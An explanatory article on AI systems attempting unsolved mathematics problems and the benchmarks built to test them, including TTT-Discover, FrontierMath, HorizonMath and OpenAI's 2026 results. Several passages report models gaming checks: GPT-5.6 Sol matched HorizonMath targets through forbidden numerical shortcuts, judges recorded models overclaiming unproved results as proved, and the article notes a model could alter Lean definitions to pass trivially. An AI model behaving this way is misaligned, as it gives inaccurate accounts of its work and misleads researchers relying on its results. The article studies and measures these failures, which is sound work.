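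A discovery can be defined as any solution s whose reward R(s) is higher than that of the best known solution. This definition changes the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, because the model will later have to do many tasks reliably. When the goal is a discovery, the model can fail on nearly every attempt as long as one attempt beats the best known solution, and the model isn't needed afterward.

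Training on average reward also gives too little credit for a breakthrough. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, getting to 1,900 may need a new idea, but the reward rises by only about 5%. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to exp(β × R), where R is the attempt's reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. For example, if the record has a reward of 1 and β is 50, an attempt with a reward of 1.05 counts about 12 times as much as one that equals the record. The method adjusts β during training because too large a value early on causes instability.

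The system also chooses which earlier solutions to build on. It scores each one by the best result it has led to so far, plus a bonus if the system has rarely tried it. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, and the system then updates the model's weights. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted. They also let the same model make 25,600 attempts without learning, as many as TTT-Discover gets. The table shows five of their problems.

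| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no learning | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
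| MLA-Decode program on an MI300X chip (microseconds) | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |

The first three are mathematical problems in which any valid construction proves a bound. The last two come from competitions in programming AI chips. TTT-Discover set records on three of the five. It fell short of an earlier AI result on the second inequality and did not beat the best human on MLA-Decode. It also matched the best known answers for packing circles into a square, narrowly beat the top human score in a past algorithm contest, and raised the score on a biology benchmark from 0.64 to 0.71.

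Learning mattered most for the chip programs. On TriMul, 25,600 attempts without learning produced a program slower than the fifth-best human's, while TTT-Discover's program was faster than the winner's. The competition's organizers described the strategy of TTT-Discover's program as similar to the best human solutions, "but executed on better." On Erdős' problem, repeated attempts without learning beat AlphaEvolve's result, so an ordinary open model and a few hundred dollars would have been enough to break at least one record.

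### When more computation pays

Extra computation adds little when the answer is already known, as Cunningham argued. Asking a model about a disputed fact several times may bring out the majority view, but asking more times after that doesn't improve the answer.

Each attempt at an unsolved problem has only a small chance of success. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 25,600 attempts have about a 92% chance of including a success. At TTT-Discover's prices, each attempt costs about two cents. The check makes this useful because it finds the one good answer among thousands of bad ones. Without it, a person would have to read them all.

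A solution can also be worth much more than an answer to a single customer's question. If a $500 search makes a $100 million training run 1% cheaper, it saves $1 million, or two thousand times what the search cost. Cunningham therefore expects AI companies to spend heavily on a few common problems and very little on each customer's version of them.

Extra computation does not always help, even when answers can be checked. On tasks where the reward gave detailed feedback, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that results improved for only one or two rounds of training on the test problem, then got worse. Its experiments used only 320 attempts and a simpler training method than TTT-Discover's. A model that settles early on one kind of answer may also stop exploring. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity to try to prevent this. Some questions also depend on facts about the world that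 nobody has measured. Cunningham thinks AI can get by without new experiments only in fields with a simple underlying structure, where thinking harder can replace some of the data.

### The need for a cheap check

The main objection to these methods is that they work only where results are quick and cheap to check. A chip program can be timed in a fraction of a second, but if each check were a clinical trial, 25,600 attempts would require 25,600 trials. The developers accept this limit. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve applies to problems whose solutions can be written as algorithms and automatically verified, and TTT-Discover works only with a reward that can rise by small amounts. METR adds that most science can't be judged by a single number, and that the problems that can be are usually quick and cheap to check.

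Work from 2026 suggests that running a check is only part of the difficulty, because somebody also has to write it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would steer it toward valid solutions, whereas Google DeepMind had said that it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. The specialists often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system produced. People were still deciding what to ask, which is the part of research that Wolf thought models were worst at.

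A check can also miss something that matters. The organizers of the TriMul competition noted that the winning program stored some numbers at lower precision, which the rules allowed but which could cause errors in full-scale use. The biology benchmark has a similar weakness. It scores how well a program removes noise from measurements of single cells, but a better score is useful only if it leads to better biology. Researchers can make checking easier by measuring a stand-in for what they care about, but they then risk rewarding the wrong thing. Cunningham suggests that the same methods could make very good films if they had a good enough verifier of human taste, but someone would still have to build that verifier.

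Progress can be slow even when results are easy to check. In August 2026, METR looked at seven long-running series of records in areas such as chess programs, file compression and the speed of training small models. None showed a clear acceleration, which METR called "somewhat of a puzzle" given TTT-Discover's results. Companies may be keeping their best improvements private or may have spent far more on other kinds of discovery.

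One of the seven series, the matrix multiplication exponent, has since improved with AI's help. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven upper limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers first redesigned the calculation themselves, which let them adjust 7 million numbers, up from about 25,000 in earlier work. This redesign produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to their program produced the other 40%. The total gain was tiny, about 0.00016, and slightly smaller than the 0.000213 gain of the previous record, set in 2024.

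By then, models were also making discoveries without a search system designed for each problem. METR collected cases in mathematics and computer security in which people with no special training got a new result by giving a model a short, general instruction. METR warns that such cases can still involve a good deal of human expertise that isn't visible in the prompt, in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

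## How do tests built on unsolved problems work, and how do models score?

Ordinary exams test only what people have already worked out, and the strongest models are nearing perfect scores on them. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4. But when Epoch AI gave a pre-release version of the model 68 questions that nobody had answered, the model solved only two within the budget.

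A test by First Proof (2026) lies between these extremes. Mathematicians supply questions from their own research whose answers they have found but not published. In October 2026, thirty experts graded answers to ten such questions, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra got seven right, and a more elaborate system that uses Astra got nine. Keeping the answers secret stops models from memorizing them, but mathematicians had already solved these questions.

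Counting the discoveries that AI companies announce is a poor substitute for a test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats several complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out what the work cost and how much mathematicians helped. Part of a solution may also have been in the literature already. A company that announces five solutions might have tried ten problems or ten thousand. If researchers set the list of problems in advance, they know how many the AI failed to solve, which gives them what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator."

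To grade answers to open problems, researchers have tried custom checking programs, proofs in Lean, and panels of judges.

### Answers that a program can check

Epoch AI released FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and expanded it to 50 on July 31. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and each has its own verifier. Research mathematics usually ends in a written proof, which takes experts a lot of work to check. The benchmark avoids this by including only problems whose solutions a program can test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement.

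The solution to some problems is a single object, such as a polynomial. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check them all. For these, the model must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every whole number.

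Each problem also has a rating for how much a solution would matter. The questions and answers in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* define four levels:

- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this.
- **Major advance:** people across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
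- **Breakthrough:** the result would be a candidate for one of the year's best in all of mathematics.

For each of the first 14 problems, the contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving it. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, but the contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

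At the launch, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known solutions, so they could follow the instructions. On the unsolved versions, they sometimes tried to find an answer by optimization when the problem probably needed a new concept, and at other times identified the problem as unsolved and stopped.

### The M23 problem

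One of the original 14 problems shows how an answer can be easy to check but very hard to find. The task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a collection called M23.

The symmetries are rearrangements of a polynomial's roots, the values of x that make it zero. For example, the polynomial (x² − 2)(x² − 3) has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange four roots, but most break an equation that the roots satisfy. √2 can't trade places with √3, because squaring one gives 2 and squaring the other gives 3. The only allowed rearrangements are to swap √2 with −√2, swap √3 with −√3, do both, or do nothing. These four rearrangements are the polynomial's Galois group.

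The 23 roots of a degree-23 polynomial can be rearranged in about 2.6 × 10²² ways, and for almost every such polynomial, all of these rearrangements are allowed. M23 contains only 10,200,960 of them, or about one in 2.5 quadrillion, so trying polynomials at random is hopeless. But algebra software can quickly check a proposed polynomial by computing its Galois group.

Mathematicians wanted this polynomial because of the inverse Galois problem, the question of whether every finite group of symmetries belongs to some polynomial with rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions). The basic building blocks of finite groups include 26 exceptional ones that fit no general pattern. Between 1984 and 1989, researchers settled the question for all of these except M23.

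The prompt on Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* page is only a few lines long and requires coefficients with fewer than 100 digits. Epoch AI estimated that about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well, 5 to 10 had seriously tried it, and an expert might need 3 to 12 months to solve it. It rated a solution a major advance and put the chance that one existed in the required form at 95–99%.

Six mathematicians solved it in August 2026. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial that begins x²³ − 184x²¹ − 1150x²⁰ and ends with −3,150,159,884,154. No coefficient has more than 14 digits.

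Huang and colleagues worked with curves instead of searching through polynomials. The standard method looks for a curve that has the right symmetries and is the only one of its type, because the equations of such a curve can be written with rational numbers. This method fails for M23 because no type has exactly one curve. Huang and colleagues took the type with the fewest curves, which has seven, and computed all seven numerically. They expected the curves to be so closely related that none would be rational by itself, but one was, and they have "no conceptual explanation" for it.

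Some steps of this calculation were not rigorous, since the researchers used decimal approximations and guessed the exact numbers behind them. They then checked the resulting polynomials with exact algebra, so the guesses did not make the result less reliable. A verifier helps people as much as models by making it safe to use methods that nobody would accept in a proof.

### Who gets the credit?

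A verifier can confirm that a polynomial is correct, but it can't show who had the idea or whether the problem was worth solving. Both questions caused difficulties in the benchmark's first year, and Epoch AI changed its rules along the way.

The first recorded AI solution came in March 2026. The mathematician Will Brian had contributed the problem, a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. He and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019 but failed to prove it then or in several later attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three other models also solved the problem at least some of the time when Epoch AI ran them in its own setup. Brian planned to publish the result.

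On July 31, Epoch AI removed the problem because it had decided that the conjecture was not notable enough. The conjecture was only seven years old, and the lowest rating now requires at least ten. In early March, Epoch AI had dropped another problem after deciding that a solution would not be publishable in its own right. Both decisions were probably fair, but it is a little awkward that they came after AI had solved the problems. Epoch AI had hoped to prevent such disputes by having mathematicians rate the problems in advance.

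It is unclear how to divide credit for the work on M23 between humans and AI. Huang and colleagues wrote all the text of their paper themselves, but used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies and check results. Some of these tasks are clerical, but devising a strategy is not. One of the six researchers said, "The boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear." Another thought that humans had made some of the most important decisions.

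On August 11, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because the core ideas had not come unambiguously from AI, as its rule at the time required. The next day it marked another problem as solved by AI. The task was to fill a 668 × 668 grid with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, which a program can check by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. An Anthropic researcher had credited the solution to three people and Claude. Epoch AI called its decision provisional, in case the team later reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

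Epoch AI credited one mixed team's result to the humans and the other's to the model, relying heavily on the teams' own accounts. This is hard to avoid because outsiders rarely see the whole exchange between a mathematician and a model. The label therefore depends partly on how the teams choose to share credit. An AI company's employees have a reason to emphasize their model's part, and mathematicians may have a reason to emphasize their own.

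On September 16, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI," for problems that people solved by directing AI and that probably would have remained unsolved without it. It moved several problems to this label. It suggests counting these problems as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes-or-no answer. This reverses the earlier default, which counted a collaboration as human unless AI had clearly supplied the core ideas. Counts of AI solutions made before and after the change can therefore differ even if nobody has solved another problem in between.

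The new rule is more useful for judging what AI adds because it depends on what would have happened without the model, but no one can observe that. For example, six experts might have solved M23 without the model, given another year.

### A looser check on more problems

Outsiders have to pay to use Epoch AI's verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. HorizonMath is a similar benchmark with public verifiers. AI agents compiled a long list of candidate problems from the literature, and human experts then narrowed it down (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). The September 2026 version has 113 problems, including ten with known solutions that serve as a reference point for difficulty.

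Most of the problems involve a number that can be calculated to many decimal places but for which nobody has an exact formula. One is an integral from a physics calculation, equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches up to 20 digits. A match is not a proof, but a simple formula is very unlikely to agree that far by accident.

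But a model can match 20 digits without finding a formula, by having its program calculate the integral numerically. Wang and colleagues forbid this and similar shortcuts, and use a language model to look for violations. They also show the model being tested at most five digits of the target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 10 acceptable answers and another 50 that matched the number but broke the rules. With the numerical check alone, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%.

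GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Max" setting did best, solving 13 of 113 problems, or 11.5%. Seven of those were among the ten with known solutions, so it solved only 6 of the 103 open problems, or about 6%. Four of the six solutions were new formulas, and two improved on the best published result. Experts checked all six. None was for a problem in the hardest of the benchmark's three levels of open problems, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude Fable models, so these scores are probably out of date.

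### Proofs in Lean

Most open questions in mathematics call for a proof that something is always true, which a verifier for finished objects can't check. FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean, which can check such proofs. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. When the benchmark appeared, the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

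Bloom had criticized people for using his site as a test of AI, because the problems vary so much. Many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to familiar techniques. For the benchmark, he picked the 68 problems he found most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

An earlier search shows why the choice of problems matters. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a system that attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It resolved nine, but some of those were parts or variants of a larger question, and it unambiguously settled only four of the original problems.

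A model must prove or disprove each of Bloom's 68 conjectures in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program, Comparator, then checks that the submission addresses exactly the original statement, because a model could otherwise change a definition to make the statement trivially true.

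Epoch AI tested five models:

| Model | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

These runs predate the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which is cheap for a result that would make a good journal paper.

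One of Astra's two solutions concerned prime numbers. If you take n different whole numbers and add up every pair, how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums? Astra proved that this number grows faster than the logarithm of n, as Erdős had conjectured. The other solution disproved a conjecture about infinite networks. A verifier like the one used for M23 could not have handled either problem, because neither has a finite object to check.

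Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. The oldest dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that with n numbers in the set, the largest had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It had already found a disproof during the main run, but Epoch AI did not count it in the score because it cost $405.

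Repeated attempts gave uneven results. Astra succeeded every time on the two problems it had solved within budget, in six attempts on one and four on the other. On two of the three additional problems it succeeded once in three attempts each, and on the 1931 problem twice in four. Epoch AI attempted 56 of the others two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without success. Adamczewski and Bloom correctly conclude that spending more finds more solutions, but the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, partly because some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

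The score of 3% may understate how much mathematics the models can do, because a model could find the right argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while translating it into Lean. A written proof can cite a known theorem, but if nobody has coded that theorem in Lean, the model has to do so itself. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

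This was one reason Epoch AI did not use Lean for its earlier benchmark. It wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing Lean, and it worried that models might exploit undiscovered bugs.

### Answers that judges assess

A benchmark that uses judges can accept ordinary written arguments instead of requiring a checkable object or a Lean proof. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models attempted each problem, with up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access. Four AI models judged the 574 submissions because human experts would have needed a very long time to read them.

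The four judges also took the test themselves. This table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge thought five of the models had solved:

| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

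Every judge ranked GPT-6 Astra first, and it averaged 14%. The judges agreed much less about the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, credited the two OpenAI models with more solutions than any other judge did, and the three Chinese models with far fewer. It may favor reasoning like its own, or it may be better at finding weaker models' mistakes. Human experts would have to check the verdicts to determine which.

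All four judges accepted eight of Astra's solutions, which makes these the best candidates for correct solutions. One concerns the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate of the number of certain arrangements on a network. The problem was to determine whether the estimate's error vanishes as every point in the network gets more connections. Other models proved that it does for networks of limited size, or reduced the problem to a step they could not prove. Astra found a bound that holds for networks of any size. But the judges may all miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a solution is right. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure when Kimi K3, working on another problem, wrote a program and a second program to check it. The two agreed because both contained the same mistake.

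Judges can also give credit for partial progress, which a verifier or Lean generally can't. Li and colleagues had them sort incomplete answers into trivial, nontrivial and breakthrough progress. On average, the judges found that Astra solved the problem or made at least nontrivial progress 84% of the time. The figure was 74% for Kimi K3 and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more problems. If these judgments are roughly right, a test that records only complete solutions misses most of what models contribute to open problems.

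The judges also recorded overclaiming, which means presenting an unproved result as proved. A typical case is testing many examples and then concluding that the result always holds. Depending on the judge, Astra overclaimed in 0% to 10% of its submissions, Kimi K3 in 40% to 73%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, in 30% to 93%. The judges disagreed this much about the same submissions, so no single percentage is very reliable. But every judge found that Astra overclaimed far less often than Kimi K3, which matters to a mathematician who has to decide which of a hundred claimed proofs to read.

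The overall score of 14% also combines very different results across subjects. According to the Qwen judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. The difference probably comes from the kinds of problems chosen more than from physics being easier. The mathematics problems include broad, old conjectures such as Goldbach's, from 1742, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many of the physics problems ask for an extension of something specific in a recent paper. The same model would score higher on a benchmark with more problems of that narrower kind.

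UQ, a benchmark from 2025, has 500 questions that people asked in online communities and nobody answered. These questions are closer to what people want to know. Automated screening filters the models' answers, and then community members verify those that remain. However, a question can remain unanswered because it is vague or because few people saw it. Wang and colleagues think that ambiguous questions and unreliable screening limit what UQ can show.

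### Biases in problems that are easy to check

FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath both favor questions whose answer is a concrete object. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says its problems lean toward combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and number theory. The problems may also leave out the slower work of building a theory. At the launch, Epoch AI warned that AI might be especially good at problems that programs can check, in which case progress on the benchmark would be weaker evidence of AI's ability in the rest of mathematics.

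There is now some evidence that AI is not confined to searching for mathematical objects such as counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. These results don't show how well AI builds theories.

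Some of the problems may also have no solution. One HorizonMath task is to find three 10 × 10 grids, each with the digits 0 to 9 exactly once in every row and column. Laying any two of the grids on top of each other must produce all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Mathematicians don't know whether three such grids exist. A verifier could confirm them instantly, but if there are none, no model will ever pass, and a proof that they don't exist would not count as a correct answer.

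Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems in its collection are unsolvable as stated. It has dropped one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough answer existed. It has also removed two because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, and one of those, about untying knots, had been its example of a breakthrough. A success on these tests is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. Tests that use Lean largely avoid this difficulty, because a model can also succeed by proving a conjecture false.

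Once a problem's solution is public, later models can look it up or learn it in training, so Epoch AI retires the problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems. For this reason, it doesn't publish percentage scores on this benchmark for any individual model, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but not which of two models is better.

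FrontierMath Erdős keeps solved problems on its list and gives scores, but it will have the same difficulty. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's October release. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to include a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before each model's training data ended.

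That keeps the comparison between new models fair, but it leaves only the problems that nobody could solve. Suppose a new model can solve 10 of the original 68, and 8 of those are among the 17. It would have scored 15% on the full list, but it scores 4% on the other 51, barely more than GPT-6 Astra scored in September.

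## What has AI solved in mathematics?

Most of the first Erdős problems that AI helped get listed as solved had been solved already. In the fall of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one into ChatGPT and learned from it that the answer was in the literature. He and Mark Sellke, who had just joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped settle about 100 Erdős problems in the months that followed, mostly through literature searches.

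People had also been marking problems as solved after finding existing solutions. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. So the early counts of Erdős problems "solved by AI" are a poor guide to how much new mathematics AI was producing.

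The new results of 2025 were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says an expert in the right area might have found any one of these improvements in a few months.

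### From First Proof to the summer of 2026

The First Proof team wanted to know whether models could write the whole argument for a research question. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that the team published ten questions on February 5, 2026, and its own solutions eight days later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before team members solved them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. Experts graded a later round in October, in which GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right.

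By then, models had also answered famous open questions. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* treats this as AI's first historically significant result in mathematics.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when you cut any single link has a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a set, because each edge borders two faces. Many networks have no such faces, and the proof had to cover those too. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*,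 the people involved chose the problem and told the model not to give up.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false. It concerns rules that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule will undo the first. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the rule that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A rule with a constant nonzero determinant is a counterexample if it sends two different points to the same place, because no rule can then recover the starting point. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample, even though finding one may be very hard.

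### Ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, each on a problem that had been open for at least ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs of all ten. The proofs contained no "sorry," which a Lean programmer can type in place of a missing step.

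In the headline result, Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. Groups are the collections of symmetries that appeared in the M23 problem, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate it as closely as you like. Mathematicians had proved many theorems about sofic groups without knowing whether any other groups existed.

To picture another of the ten results, suppose you draw a line between every two people at a party and give each line one of k colors, so that no triangle has all three sides the same color. With two colors this is possible for at most five people, and with three colors for at most 16. Erdős asked how fast this limit grows as you add colors. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that it grows faster than any exponential function of k.

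OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000 at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it spent $2,000 on without solving. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

The same newsletter quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both already available to the public, could also prove that non-sofic groups exist when people asked them in an ordinary chat, without hints. The people asking already knew that the problem could be solved, which makes it much easier to decide where to spend effort. Some of the August results had probably been possible for a while before anyone tried.

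In September, OpenAI's internal model also settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven. The model's proof allows only smooth forces to push the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumors circulated among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

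### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. This time it also said that it had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues collected the main figures four days later. The last column below and the counts marked "about" are calculated from their percentages.

| | Number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with any result | 372 | 9.3% |
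| Fully solved | about 234 (63% of 372) | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 (27%) | 2.5% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 (42%) | 3.9% |

The model fully solved about one problem in 17. The August announcement did not include the number of problems attempted. With a success rate this low, the model will probably fail on a similar problem, but it is cheap enough to be worth trying for a mathematician.

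A success rate means little, however, unless we know how difficult the problems were. AlphaEvolve improved on 34% of its 67 problems in 2025, and OpenAI had announced a rate of 45% before the October release. The 5.9% is more impressive than a comparison with these figures suggests, because it counts complete answers to questions that specialists considered important. The release includes claimed results on 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), although language models produced that ranking by comparing pairs of problems, and it does not represent an expert consensus.

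Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts, which this figure excludes, cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. This is still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

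By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Repairs are normal for new proofs, and 17 out of 372 is not many. But more than 200 of the results had no complete Lean proof, so people had to read them to find errors. For the rest, someone still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. Outsiders could not see the prompts for the rest.

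In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out the results he most wanted to understand, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which you give each point of a network one of many colors, and each link has a rule that fixes the color at one end once you know the color at the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, you can find it by choosing a color for one point and following the rules outward. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to be broken, so that with enough colors, even telling a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which only 1% can hold is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. The proof implies that for many practical problems of finding the best arrangement, no efficient method can do better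 than the approximate methods people already use.

Another result is a faster way to multiply very large numbers. The best earlier method took about n × log n steps for numbers with n digits, and the new one takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers with a trillion digits, this saves less than a trillionth of the steps, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. The result is interesting because it shows that multiplication can be done in fewer than n × log n steps, which had looked like a natural limit.

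He also wrote that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help."

### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

The most celebrated result of the October release concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 without using any individual primes, which is off by only 130. Mathematicians want to know how large this error can get as the numbers grow.

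In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The input s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, so you can picture it as a point on a map with the real part running from west to east. The sum only makes sense when the real part is above 1, but a standard method extends the function to the rest of the map. The important question is where the function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1.

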